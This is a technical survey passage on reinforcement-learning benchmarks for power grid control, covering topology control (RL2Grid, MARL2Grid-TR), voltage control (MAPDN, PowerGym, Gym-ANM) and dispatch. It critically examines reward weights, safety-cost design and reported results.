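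Choosing a topology is difficult because there are so many options. Seven elements on two busbars have 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Half of these are mirror images of the other half, and one of the remaining 64 keeps everything together, which leaves 63 ways to split the substation. Grid2Op's notebook *Introduction* puts the number of topologies for a whole grid of 14 substations at about 1.4 billion. The limit of one substation per step reduces the choice at each step to a few hundred, but a good topology may then take several steps to reach, and the grid has to keep working after each one. According to *Introduction*, a load left alone on a busbar is in effect disconnected, which ends the episode.

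### The contests behind the benchmarks

RTE developed the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) contests to get machine learning researchers to work on this problem. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), the first contest, in 2019, used a grid of 14 substations. The winning team used deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded from the entries that real-time topology control is feasible, but found an important gap between their performance and the best possible control.

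Later contests used larger grids and allowed redispatching. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes separate tracks for robustness and adaptability, and *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) presents a fourth edition with a large share of renewables and several batteries. The baseline controller for that edition combined hand-written rules with a trained policy, as was common among contest entries.

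The contests provided a simulator and a set of grids, but no lasting comparison between methods. Each contest used its own time series, and entrants chose their own inputs and shortlists of actions. The contest entries therefore could not run directly on RL2Grid's tasks. The contests also did not define separate safety costs for topology control.

### RL2Grid's tasks and reward

RL2Grid turns the contest grids into a fixed set of 39 tasks, built on seven base environments. One environment has 14 substations, three have 36 and three have 118, and they differ in whether they include maintenance, an opponent or batteries. Each environment has one redispatching task. The other 32 tasks are topology tasks, which come in two levels of difficulty for the 14-substation environment and five for each of the other six. Each topology task also has two constrained variants, which adds another 64 tasks.

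The levels differ in how many actions the learner may choose from. The developers sampled topology actions uniformly, simulated them and ranked them by average survival rate. The easiest level of every environment has 50 actions, and on the larger grids each level has about six times as many as the last. On the 36-substation grids, the levels have 50, 302, 1,829, 11,071 and 66,978 actions. This preselection gives the learner knowledge it would otherwise have to acquire by causing blackouts. Because the developers scored actions one at a time, the ranking may leave out actions that help only as part of a sequence.

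The reward at each step has three parts:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{survive}}+\beta R_{\text{overload}}+\eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The first two parts are the bonus for each step survived and the margin on the lines, both described earlier. The third is a penalty for redispatching and for energy lost in the wires. After a search over settings, the developers chose weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 for the topology tasks, and raised $\eta$ to 0.6 for the redispatching tasks.

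The same search selected a discount factor of 0.9, which is very low for a task that lasts a month. At five minutes a step, a blackout one hour ahead counts 0.28 times as much as an immediate one, and a blackout three hours ahead only 0.02 times as much. The reference learners therefore had almost no incentive to prepare in the morning for the evening peak.

RL2Grid also offers two heuristics that imitate human operators. Both let the learner act only when some line's loading exceeds 95%. Below that level, the idle heuristic does nothing, while the recovery heuristic returns the grid to its original topology, one substation per step, starting with the substation that has changed most. Human operators also prefer the original topology, and a learner with thousands of actions to choose from rarely returns to it on its own.

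### RL2Grid's safety costs

The first constrained variant covers load shedding, which means failing to meet demand, and islanding, in which part of the grid loses its connection to the rest. If $P_{G,t}$ is the total power generated at step $t$, $P_{D,t}$ the total demand and $N_{I,t}$ the number of islands, the cost is

$$C_{\text{LSI}}(t)=\mathbb{1}(P_{G,t}<P_{D,t})+\mathbb{1}(N_{I,t}>0)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The cost limit is zero. Since either event also ends the episode, the total for an episode is 0, 1 or 2, and its average mostly reflects how often the grid collapses. The total is the same whether the collapse comes after an hour or on the last day of the month.

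The second variant covers line overloads:

$$C_{\text{TLO}}(t)=\sum_{\ell}\big(O_{\ell,t}+D_{\ell,t}\big)$$

Here $O_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if line $\ell$ is above its thermal limit, and $D_{\ell,t}$ is 1 if the simulator has disconnected the line to protect it. A line that is overloaded for two steps and then out of service for ten adds 12 to the total, provided $D_{\ell,t}$ stays at 1 while the line is out. A controller can therefore have at most four such incidents in a month without exceeding the cost limit of 50. RL2Grid's appendix assigns the limit of 50 to load shedding and zero to overloads. This is probably a mistake, because it contradicts the main text and the load-shedding total, which is at most 2, could never exceed 50.

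Current versions of the Grid2Op simulator can detach individual loads and generators, and version 1.12.6, released in October 2026, includes a tutorial on doing so. A benchmark that used this feature could score a partial loss of supply by its size, whereas in RL2Grid any unmet demand ends the episode.

### Results on RL2Grid

The developers trained three standard algorithms five times each on the easiest topology level of four environments. The algorithms were PPO, DQN (a form of deep Q-learning) and SAC, which rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. The table gives average survival rates at the end of training.

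| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle | PPO with recovery | Best DQN or SAC result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 36, maintenance and opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 118, maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 118, maintenance, opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

On the smallest grid, PPO with the idle heuristic ran almost the whole month. On the larger grids, no method survived more than 0.29 of an episode, or about eight days, even with only the 50 preselected actions. Restoring the original topology beat idling for all three algorithms on the three larger grids, so the developers' remark that idling works better holds only on the smallest one.

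With redispatching actions, PPO without heuristics survived 0.17 of an episode on the smallest grid, compared with 0.74 with topology actions. On the three larger grids, it survived 0.08 to 0.25 of an episode with redispatching and 0.04 to 0.07 with topology actions. SAC and TD3, another algorithm for continuous actions, never exceeded 0.08.

Each run stopped after 48 hours, and the learners that used heuristics completed considerably fewer steps because the heuristics need extra computation. These learners still did better on the small grid, so the heuristics' advantage there is convincing. The ranking of the algorithms is less certain. The developers note that SAC and DQN scored lower than expected on the 14-substation grid, and they planned longer runs and further tuning.

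These tables also lack a baseline controller that never acts, so it is hard to tell whether surviving 0.18 of a month on the largest grid is any better than doing nothing.

For the constrained tasks, the developers tested only a Lagrangian version of PPO on the 14-substation grid. It survived poorly and still often exceeded the cost limits. Its overloads were worse than those of the learners without constraints, and the developers suspect that the constraints make the problem harder to optimise. The low discount factor may also have contributed, because events three hours away barely affect what the learner optimises, including the collapse that will incur the cost. With a cost limit of zero, the penalty weight can only rise.

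One remedy is to change where training episodes start. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, recorded the states in which a learner had acted unsafely and restarted some episodes from them, less often as training went on. They tested this on redispatching in a grid of six substations, with a cost whenever a line's loading exceeded 95%. Over 50 runs per method, PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, earned more reward and incurred less cost with these restarts. The Lagrangian versions also reached a better trade-off between reward and cost. The idea is promising, but a grid this small with continuous actions lacks most of what made RL2Grid's topology tasks difficult.

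### Dividing the grid among several controllers

Real grids have several control centres, each responsible for its own area. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the Grid2Op grids among cooperating learners. For topology control, it uses three learners on the 14-substation grid, four on the 36-substation grid and eleven on the 118-substation grid. Each learner controls an area with many internal connections and few external ones. It can observe either the whole grid or only its own area, plus some information from neighbours about shared lines. All learners receive the same reward and safety costs, because a switch in one area can overload a line in another.

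MARL2Grid-TR uses the same two safety costs as RL2Grid, with a limit of zero for load shedding and islanding and 50 for overloads. It also keeps the three-part reward for topology control but sets all three weights to 1, and it uses a discount factor of 0.99. Returns from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable, although both report survival. The appendix appears to reverse the subtraction in the overload term, so an overload would increase the reward if the term were implemented as printed, while the accompanying text describes a penalty.

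Marchesini and colleagues trained several methods, including PPO, MAPPO and QPLEX, five times each on the 14-substation grid and then tested them on two years of data. Each episode lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days. PPO here is a single controller that observes the whole grid. MAPPO is a multi-agent form of PPO that uses information about the whole grid during training but gives each learner its own policy. QPLEX is a multi-agent method related to deep Q-learning.

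| Controller | Average survival rate | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.79 | 22 days |
| PPO | 0.38 | 11 days |
| MAPPO, Lagrangian, load shedding and islanding | 0.19 | 5 days |
| Doing nothing | 0.18 | 5 days |
| QPLEX | 0.04 | 27 hours |
| MAPPO, Lagrangian, overloads | 0.04 | 27 hours |
| PPO, Lagrangian, load shedding and islanding | 0.04 | 27 hours |
| PPO, Lagrangian, overloads | 0.01 | 7 hours |

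Only MAPPO and PPO clearly outperformed taking no action. Of the five other learned controllers, four did worse than taking no action and one did about the same. MAPPO performed similarly on new data and in training, where it survived about 0.84 of an episode.

Marchesini and colleagues take MAPPO's lead over PPO as evidence for dividing control, but RL2Grid's results suggest that part of the lead may come from shorter action lists. On the same grid, a single PPO controller survived 74% of an episode when it had only 50 preselected actions. MAPPO's three learners choose among 61, 55 and 89 actions each. Testing a single controller against a divided one with equally long lists would separate the two explanations.

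The idle heuristic had the opposite effect here from the one in RL2Grid. With it, average survival on the 14-substation grid settled at about 0.20, close to the score for doing nothing. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that useful topology changes are rare and often need several learners to act together over several steps. Learners that can act only in emergencies get few chances to discover such sequences.

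Topology control failed altogether on the 118-substation grid, where MAPPO's survival rate stayed close to zero. One of the eleven learners has 65,706 possible actions, while another has 52. An action that relieves a nearby line often overloads a distant one, and the penalty may arrive too late for the learner to connect it with the action. Early random switching can also put the grid into a state from which it can't recover.

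Redispatching on the same grid went much better. Local learners manage renewables and batteries, and another learner adjusts the other generators across the grid. The reward is 1 minus the average loading of the connected lines, so it barely reflects individual overloads. On a grid with 186 lines, one line going from 90% to 150% of its limit lowers the reward by only about 0.003. All the learners also used a heuristic that reconnects available lines and then takes no action while loadings are low.

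In the two-year test, an agent that did nothing survived 0.29 of an episode and the heuristic alone 0.34. MASAC, the multi-agent form of SAC, reached 0.25, MAPPO 0.58 and the single PPO controller 0.67. MAPPO was ahead after 3 million training steps, but PPO had overtaken it by about 10 million. The ranking of these two methods thus depends on when training stops, and RL2Grid's 48-hour limit has the same weakness.

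These rates are higher than the 0.18 and 0.25 that PPO achieved at redispatching on RL2Grid's 118-substation grids, but they aren't evidence of longer operation, because RL2Grid's episodes may be longer. An episode on this grid in MARL2Grid-TR has 2,017 steps, or one week, so 0.67 is about 4.7 days. If RL2Grid's episodes on the large grids last a month, as its text describes, 0.18 and 0.25 are about 5 and 7 days. The comparison also doesn't show which controller is better, because the data and the outages differ and a one-week episode can't record survival beyond a week.

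### Low costs and short episodes

Marchesini and colleagues plot survival against safety cost for the Lagrangian controllers and call their constraint satisfaction promising, despite the poor survival. When the grid collapses early, a controller has fewer steps in which to incur costs, so the low safety costs could come from safe control or from short episodes.

The best Lagrangian controller did not control load shedding and islanding safely in training, where it survived about 0.21 of an episode on average. An episode that runs to the end contributes 1 to that average, so at most about 21% of episodes did so and at least about 79% ended in collapse. If every collapse involved unmet demand or islanding, as the benchmark's description implies, the average total cost was at least about 0.79, which exceeds the controller's limit of zero. A cost that small is easy to mistake for success because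 the other limit is 50. If the recorded cost was lower, some collapses must have happened in a way that neither indicator counts, such as a power flow calculation without a solution.

Discounting could also make the cost look small. The constraint's formal definition discounts costs, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a collapse after 1,600 steps, a fifth of the way through the month, adds only about a ten-millionth to the total.

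The overload cost limit of 50 applies to a full month. In the test, the Lagrangian MAPPO controller lasted 0.04 of a month, or 27 hours, for which a proportional limit would be 2. If its total overload cost were 10, it would be well within the benchmark's limit while incurring costs at five times the rate allowed over a full month.

The constrained controllers tended to settle on a single topology change that increases spare line capacity, and then kept the grid running for roughly 20% of the episode. In the load-shedding variant, this was barely distinguishable from doing nothing. The overload variant did much worse than doing nothing in the test, so its actions must have hastened the collapse. A learner that gains from short episodes would behave like this, but so would one that failed to learn. QPLEX, which had no safety costs to avoid, also survived only 4% of an episode.

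Episode-level records would resolve much of this uncertainty if they included, for each test episode, the step at which it ended, why it ended, and both costs at every step until then. Researchers could then run the Lagrangian controller, plain MAPPO and the do-nothing controller from the same starting hour on the same data, and add up the overloads only until the first of the three runs collapses. If the Lagrangian controller has fewer overloads over that shared period, it controlled the flows more safely while it lasted, but if it has as many as the others, its low total came from stopping sooner.

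Explaining the collapses would take another training run in which every step lost to a collapse adds to the safety cost. If survival then rises well above 0.04, the original cost had rewarded early collapse. If survival stays low, the learner more likely never found a workable way to control the grid.

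## Benchmarks for voltage control on distribution grids

A distribution grid carries power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. One of its main safety limits is on the voltage at each connection point, or bus. Engineers express voltage in per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 per unit on a 400-volt line is 420 volts.

Three open-source environments turn voltage control into an RL task. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAPDN, in which many solar inverters cooperate. *PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) has a single controller operate the grid's capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries. *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021) is a framework for designing tasks with generators and storage. All three subtract voltage violations from the reward instead of returning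 a separate safety cost, so the reward weights determine the trade-off between energy and safe voltage.

### Why voltage leaves its band

Take one house at the end of a line whose supply end stays at 1 per unit. A simplified form of the equations that Wang and colleagues use gives the voltage at the house and the power lost in the line:

$$v\approx 1+rp+xq,\qquad P_{\text{loss}}\approx r\,(p^2+q^2)$$

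Here $p$ and $q$ are the active and reactive power that the house feeds into the line, and $r$ and $x$ are the line's resistance and reactance, all per unit. In the evening the house draws power, so $p$ is negative and the voltage falls. At noon its solar panels export power, so $p$ is positive and the voltage rises.

Suppose $r=0.06$, $x=0.02$ and the panels export $p=1$. The voltage is 1.06, above the usual limit of 1.05, and the line loses 0.06. The inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into alternating current, can also absorb reactive power. Absorbing 0.5 lowers the voltage to 1.05 but raises the loss to 0.075. Returning the voltage to 1 would require absorbing 3, which would raise the loss to 0.6.

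Grid codes traditionally barred solar inverters from controlling voltage, but a 2018 standard, IEEE 1547, requires new inverters to be capable of it. Older equipment works in steps. A tap changer or regulator changes a transformer's turns ratio, and a capacitor supplies reactive power when switched on. *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (2026) uses a tap changer with 11 positions, spaced 0.6% of voltage apart. A language model schedules the tap changer and capacitors a day ahead, and an RL controller adjusts the inverters every 15 minutes. This division suits the equipment because switching wears out mechanical devices and they react too slowly to passing clouds.

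The table compares the three environments. For Gym-ANM it describes ANM6-Easy, the task released with the framework.

| | MAPDN | PowerGym | ANM6-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 33, 141 and 322 buses | 13, 34 and 123 buses; 8,500 nodes | 6 buses |
| Time step | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Controllers | 6, 22 or 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Observations | Loads, solar output and voltages in the controller's region | All voltages and device settings | Full state, including battery charge and time of day |
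| Actions | Reactive power of solar inverters | Capacitor switches, regulator taps, battery power | Caps on renewable output, battery power, reactive power |
| Overloads | Reward of −200 and end of episode | No term in the reward | Excess flow added to the penalty |
| Main scores | Share of steps with every voltage in the band; power loss | Total reward | Discounted return |

### MAPDN and its voltage barrier functions

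In MAPDN, each inverter has its own controller, and controllers in the same region share observations. The inverters are rated 20% above the panels' peak output. At full sun, an inverter therefore has reactive capacity equal to $\sqrt{1.2^2-1^2}\approx 0.66$ of that peak, compared with 1.2 at night, so its capacity is smallest when solar power pushes the voltage highest. As a precaution, the environment restricts the controllers to 60% or 80% of this capacity, depending on the network.

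The data cover three years of Portuguese electricity consumption and Belgian solar generation. Wang and colleagues interpolated both to three-minute steps and added random noise. Interpolation smooths out sudden changes, so the benchmark is a weak test of how controllers respond to sudden cloud cover, which is one of the main arguments for fast control.

All the controllers receive the same reward:

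$$r=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i} l_v(v_i)\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}|q_k|$$

The first term averages a penalty $l_v$ over all $|V|$ buses. The second, weighted by $\alpha=0.1$, averages the reactive power of the $n$ inverters as an easily computed substitute for power loss. Wang and colleagues call $l_v$ a voltage barrier function, but the functions in MAPDN are ordinary penalties because they stay finite. In optimisation, a barrier usually grows without bound near a limit, which prevents a solution from crossing it.

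The L1 function is the distance from nominal voltage, $|v-1|$, and L2 is its square. The third function, called Bowl, is nearly flat around nominal voltage and steep outside the band. The published formulas give these penalties:

| Voltage | L1 | L2 | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1.03 | 0.030 | 0.0009 | 0.0019 |
| 1.05 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 |
| 1.06 | 0.060 | 0.0036 | 0.0250 |

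L1 rewards moving a voltage from 1.02 to 1.01 as much as moving it from 1.07 to 1.06, so a learner may use reactive power to adjust voltages that are already safe. L2 largely avoids this but gives little incentive to correct a small violation. Lowering a voltage from 1.06 to 1.05 reduces the penalty by 0.0011 under L2, 0.010 under L1 and about 0.020 under Bowl.

Wang and colleagues trained seven multi-agent algorithms with each function, using five random seeds, and compared the results with two conventional methods, droop control and optimal power flow. Under droop control, each inverter responds only to its own voltage, absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises. Optimal power flow calculates the settings that minimise losses within the limits, and needs an accurate model of the whole grid. The next table gives the percentage of steps in which every voltage was in the band, with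 the average power loss in brackets. MADDPG, one of the stronger algorithms, uses information about the whole grid during training, as MAPPO does.

| Controller | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 70.6 (0.069) | 37.9 (0.956) | 32.1 (0.038) |
| Droop control | 100 (0.082) | 100 (1.519) | 99.4 (0.061) |
| Optimal power flow | 100 (0.056) | 100 (0.819) | 86.8 (0.057) |
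| MADDPG, L1 | 92.0 (0.071) | 92.3 (1.525) | 77.7 (0.070) |
| MADDPG, L2 | 79.7 (0.063) | 68.9 (1.007) | 67.3 (0.053) |
| MADDPG, Bowl | 89.0 (0.073) | 91.6 (1.350) | 67.7 (0.065) |
| MAPPO, Bowl | 70.6 (0.150) | 75.0 (1.500) | 44.6 (0.097) |

None of the 21 combinations of algorithm and barrier function matched droop control on safety on any of the networks. On the smallest network, MAPPO with the Bowl barrier function was no safer than leaving the inverters idle and lost twice as much power. Some learned controllers lost less power than droop control but had more violations. The comparison is somewhat uneven because droop control relies on a fast control loop inside the inverter, while the learned controllers act every three minutes. The learned controllers' scores also come from only ten test episodes, compared with 100 for the conventional methods.

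The best barrier function depends on how one summarises the results. Wang and colleagues recommend L2 for the 322-bus network, where it had the best median across the seven algorithms, but the safest learner there was MADDPG with L1.

The reward also differs from the main safety score because it averages over buses, while the safety score counts a step as failed if any bus is outside the band. On the 322-bus network, MADDPG with L1 had 2.3% of voltages outside the band but failed 22% of steps. On the 141-bus network, which learner is safer depends on the measure. With L1, the IPPO algorithm kept every voltage within the band in more steps than COMA did (77.3% versus 73.9%), but it also had a larger share of voltages outside the band (13.8% versus 8.9%).

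On a summer day, the learned controllers lost control of some buses after 6 p.m. on the two smaller networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the controllers had mostly learned to handle strong sun, which was more frequent in training. These baselines date from 2021, but researchers still use the environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (2025) describes it as a common benchmark, and *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes all three networks.

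### PowerGym

PowerGym is difficult because its discrete controls can be combined in so many ways. Even the 13-bus grid has two capacitors, three regulators with 33 positions each and a battery with 33 power levels, which makes about 4.7 million joint actions. A variant lets the battery's power vary continuously. Each episode lasts one day and never ends early.

The reward subtracts three terms:

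$$r=-f_{\text{volt}}-f_{\text{ctrl}}-w\,\frac{\text{power loss}}{\text{total power}}$$

The voltage term $f_{\text{volt}}$ adds up how far each bus's voltage lies outside the band from 0.95 to 1.05. Many buses have three phases, each with its own voltage, and the term counts only the phase furthest outside the band. The control term $f_{\text{ctrl}}$ penalizes wear. It adds 1/33 for each capacitor switch or regulator step, plus a penalty for discharging batteries.

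Under these weights, a bus that is 0.01 per unit outside the band for an hour adds a penalty of 0.01, while moving a regulator by one step adds 0.03. Leaving the violation alone therefore gives a lower total penalty unless it would last at least four hours or the same step would correct several buses. The weight $w$ is 10 on the 13- and 123-bus grids and 1 on the other two, so saving 1% of total power offsets ten times as much voltage excess on the first pair as on the second.

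Fan and colleagues trained PPO and SAC with ten seeds, using half of the demand profiles for training and half for testing. SAC learned faster and finished with a higher reward on all four grids. Making the battery actions continuous hardly changed SAC's results. On the 123-bus grid, multiplying demand by 2.5 increased voltage violations and made the controller use its batteries more. When the reward also required each battery to end the day at its initial charge, the controller discharged them less and violations rose further. Power loss barely improved during training. The only baseline without learning was a random policy, so the experiments do not establish whether SAC is better than an ordinary voltage regulator.

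### Gym-ANM

ANM6-Easy, the Gym-ANM task, is small enough to understand completely. Its grid has three loads, a wind farm, solar panels, a battery and a connection to the main supply. The same 24 hours repeat indefinitely and are designed to include three problems. Wind power overloads the lines at night, electric vehicles overload one line in the morning and evening unless the battery supplies some of the power, and wind and solar power together exceed local demand in the afternoon.

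If the controller requests something a device can't do, such as discharging an empty battery, the environment substitutes the nearest possible action. This action repair covers only the devices' own limits. Voltages and line flows can still exceed theirs, at a price set by the reward:

$$r_t=-\big(\Delta E_t+\lambda\,\phi_t\big),\qquad \lambda=1000$$

The energy term $\Delta E_t$ includes line losses, energy stored in the battery (subtracted when the battery discharges it) and curtailed renewable energy. The penalty $\phi_t$ is the sum of all voltage excesses and excess line flows, in per unit, multiplied by the step length of 0.25 hours. A voltage excess of 0.01 therefore counts the same as a line overload of 0.01.

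The reward can't fall below −100 in normal operation, so once the excesses add up to 0.4, worse violations don't lower it further. If the grid collapses, the reward is −20,000 and the episode ends. With the task's discount factor of 0.995, this equals the value of receiving −100 at every step forever, so a controller can't gain by causing a blackout.

Henry and Ernst compared PPO and SAC with model predictive control, which uses a model of the grid to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. For PPO and SAC, they averaged the best return from each of five seeds.

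| Controller | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Planner with perfect forecasts, 8 hours ahead | −14.7 |
| SAC | −56.1 |
| PPO | −93.6 |
| Planner that assumes nothing will change | −129.1 |

The learners beat the planner that used constant forecasts, but they had trained for three million steps, or about 31,000 repetitions of the same day. A planner with perfect forecasts is a fairer comparison. Its best return was −99.7 when it planned two hours ahead, −57.5 with four hours and −14.7 with eight. SAC did about as well as the planner with four hours of perfect forecasts. Even −14.7 may not be the best possible return, because the planner's simplified model ignores reactive power and assumes that all voltages are close to nominal.

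The learners also chose actions in about half a millisecond, while the eight-hour planner took 62 milliseconds. The difference hardly matters on such a small grid with 15 minutes between actions.

### How the penalty weight ranks policies

The table gives the reward per hour under the Gym-ANM formula for two policies, using the house from the start of this section. Policy A leaves the inverter idle, which results in a loss of 0.06 and a voltage excess of 0.01. Policy B absorbs 0.5 of reactive power, which raises the loss to 0.075 but removes the excess.

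| Weight $\lambda$ | Policy A | Policy B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.070 | −0.075 | A |
| 2 | −0.080 | −0.075 | B |
| 1,000 | −10.060 | −0.075 | B |

The order reverses at $\lambda=1.5$, although neither policy has changed. At a weight of 2, B scores better than A, but full safety is still not optimal. Each extra unit of reactive power absorbed reduces the penalty by $0.02\lambda$ and increases the loss by $0.12|q|$, so the best policy absorbs $\lambda/6$. At $\lambda=2$ that is one third, which leaves the voltage at about 1.053. The voltage falls to 1.05 only if the weight is at least 3. On a line with twice the reactance, absorbing 0.25 is enough, which requires a weight of 0.75. A weight tuned on one feeder can therefore be too low or needlessly high on another.

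A very large penalty weight avoids most violations but makes returns a poor measure of efficiency. At $\lambda=1000$, a voltage excess of 0.0001, or 0.04 volts on a 400-volt line, is penalized more than all the energy lost in the line under policy A, so returns mostly reflect tiny violations. Henry and Ernst accept that even a large weight doesn't guarantee compliance, and suggest making the limits in the environment stricter than the real ones. Su and colleagues likewise find that penalties in the reward often fail to enforce hard physical limits.

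The choice of weight also depends on how harmful a violation is, which researchers disagree about. Wang and colleagues picked voltage control partly because it tolerates failure relatively well. *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control* (Qu, Ma and Wu, 2024) gives priority to the voltage limit and accepts higher power losses, because large fluctuations can damage equipment irreversibly. Publishing average loss and average violation separately would let readers apply their own weight. MAPDN's scores nearly allow this, but a single return from Gym-ANM can't be separated into loss and violation afterwards.

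### Turning penalties into separate costs

To use these environments with constrained methods, researchers have to compute a cost from the voltages and remove the old penalty from the reward, so that violations don't count twice. Qu and colleagues did this for MAPDN, keeping only the reactive-power term as the reward, and tried three costs. The first is 1 if any bus is outside the band. The second is 0.5 if up to a tenth of buses are outside and 1 if more are. The third is the average distance from nominal voltage, which gives the learner the most detailed feedback but doesn't identify violations. For example, it is the same for ten buses at 1.01 as for nine at 1.00 and one at 1.10, although only the second case contains a violation.

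The Lagrangian method MA-DELC learns two estimates of the cost. It uses a long-run estimate to guide the policy. It adjusts the penalty weight with an estimate for the current step, because errors in the long-run estimate could make the policy look safer than it is. MA-DELC reportedly achieves better results on MAPDN than standard multi-agent methods.

The cost limit is looser than it appears. Qu and colleagues rescale costs to lie between −1 and 1 and set the limit at −0.5. If the rescaling is linear, a safe step counts as −1 and a violation as 1 under the first cost, so the limit permits violations in a quarter of all steps. Under the second cost, half of all steps could have a few buses outside the band. Pan and colleagues describe PowerZooJax, which needs no such conversion because its distribution task returns the number of buses outside the band as a separate cost.

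Several constrained controllers from 2025 and 2026 address related but different tasks, so their results can't be compared with the scores above. *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) coordinates electric vehicle charging with a Lagrangian version of MAPPO. Over 100 episodes, it reduced voltage violations by about 45% and energy cost by up to 10.7% relative to other learners. The method also uses a transformer network to track how observations change over time. The paper credits both components, so the 45% reduction doesn't measure the effect of the Lagrangian part alone.

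*Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) adds a safety filter to MADDPG. The filtered version earned more reward than plain MADDPG and MAPPO, whose rewards included voltage penalties. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because the filter corrects unsafe actions before they incur a penalty. Comparing energy costs without the penalties would show whether the filter has any further benefit. Filtering also addresses a concern raised in *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), that a safe final policy isn't enough if the controller explores unsafely while it learns. The main scores of MAPDN, PowerGym and Gym-ANM don't count violations during training.

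Even when violations are moved out of the reward, the designer may still have to choose how much each type counts. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses a separate cost, which is a weighted sum of voltage excess, line overload and failed power flow calculations.

*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) applies a PID-controlled Lagrangian method to distribution grids and proposes a new safety score, which multiplies the average daily violation cost by the fraction of steps with violations. The score is meant to penalise chronically unsafe controllers, but it can favour controllers with rare, severe failures. For example, if two controllers have the same average daily cost of 1, one with violations in half of all steps scores 0.5, while one with violations in 1% of steps scores 0.01. The second controller's violations are on average fifty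 times as costly, but the score rates it as much safer.

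## Benchmarks for dispatch, storage and microgrids

Dispatch means deciding how much each generator on a grid produces, and unit commitment means deciding which generators to switch on. Operators commit units hours ahead because a large power station is slow to start and must then run for a minimum time. Several benchmarks cover these decisions, as well as the control of batteries and microgrids (small local grids that can run without the main one). In all of these tasks, supply must equal demand at every step.

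Suppose a city needs 150 MW. Station A can produce up to 100 MW at £20 per MWh, and station B up to 100 MW at £50. The merit-order rule uses the cheapest station first, so A produces 100 MW, B produces 50 MW, and the total cost is £4,500 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 80 MW, B has to produce 70 MW and the cost rises to £5,100. A controller that ignores the line's limit therefore looks £600 an hour cheaper.

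### An equality that a policy rarely meets

A policy's network outputs continuous numbers. It might set A to 100 MW and B to 49.2 MW, which leaves the city 0.8 MW short. On a real grid, a shortage slows the generators and lowers the supply frequency. Automatic reserves correct small errors, but a large one can cause a blackout.

Safe RL methods mostly handle limits of the form "no more than $d$". If demand is 150 MW, a designer can write the balance between supply and demand as two such limits, one that forbids producing more than 150 MW and one that forbids producing less, but the permitted range has zero width. A policy that explores by adding continuous random noise to its orders will almost never order exactly 150 MW. An equation solver, a connection to a larger grid, a backup generator or something else outside the policy usually has to make up the difference. Which of these a benchmark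 uses determines which mistakes show up in the safety costs.

*Reduced Policy Optimization for Continuous Control with Hard Constraints* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces an optimal power flow benchmark in which the controller must minimise cost on a grid of 14 buses with five generators and five batteries. The controller sets 42 quantities, including the voltage at each bus. These quantities must satisfy 28 equations, because active and reactive power each have to balance at all 14 buses, and stay within 58 upper and lower bounds.

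With 42 quantities and 28 equations, only 14 quantities are free. In Reduced Policy Optimization (RPO), the policy therefore chooses those 14, and a solver computes the other 28 from the power flow equations. In the city example, if the policy chooses 40 MW for A, the solver assigns 110 MW to B. That exceeds B's maximum, so a second stage raises A and lowers B by equal amounts, which keeps the system balanced, until B produces 100 MW and A produces 50 MW.

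Ding and colleagues compared RPO with general safe RL methods. For those methods, they split each equation into two inequalities. The table gives training times averaged over five runs and all other results averaged over ten. SAC with a Lagrangian uses the same learner as RPO but omits RPO's solver and correction stage.

| Method | Return | Largest violation of an equation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
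| CPO | −10.3 | 0.44 | 5 minutes |
| Safety layer | −24.1 | 11.5 | 107 minutes |
| SAC with a Lagrangian | −19.5 | 0.19 | 15 minutes |
| RPO with SAC | 42.1 | below 0.0001 | 80 minutes |

Only RPO came within the benchmark's tolerance of 0.001. The returns of the other methods mean little, because a set of voltages and flows that breaks the power flow equations can't exist on a real grid. The safety layer assumes that only one constraint is at risk at a time, which may explain its poor result. RPO also had the same advantage as a safety filter, because its solver contains the power flow equations. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the solver may need domain knowledge and that the corrections take time.

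The 58 bounds cover generator output, voltage and battery power, but not line flows, so a controller can satisfy every constraint in this benchmark while overloading a line.

### Letting the main grid absorb the difference

A local grid connected to a larger one can buy the power it lacks and sell its surplus. *EnEnv 1.0* (Bogucki, Lepak and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement in a benchmark for batteries on grids of 33, 89 and 200 buses. Each battery has its own controller, which sets the battery's charging or discharging rate every hour. Wind and solar power supply about 60% of demand, and the controllers receive imperfect forecasts.

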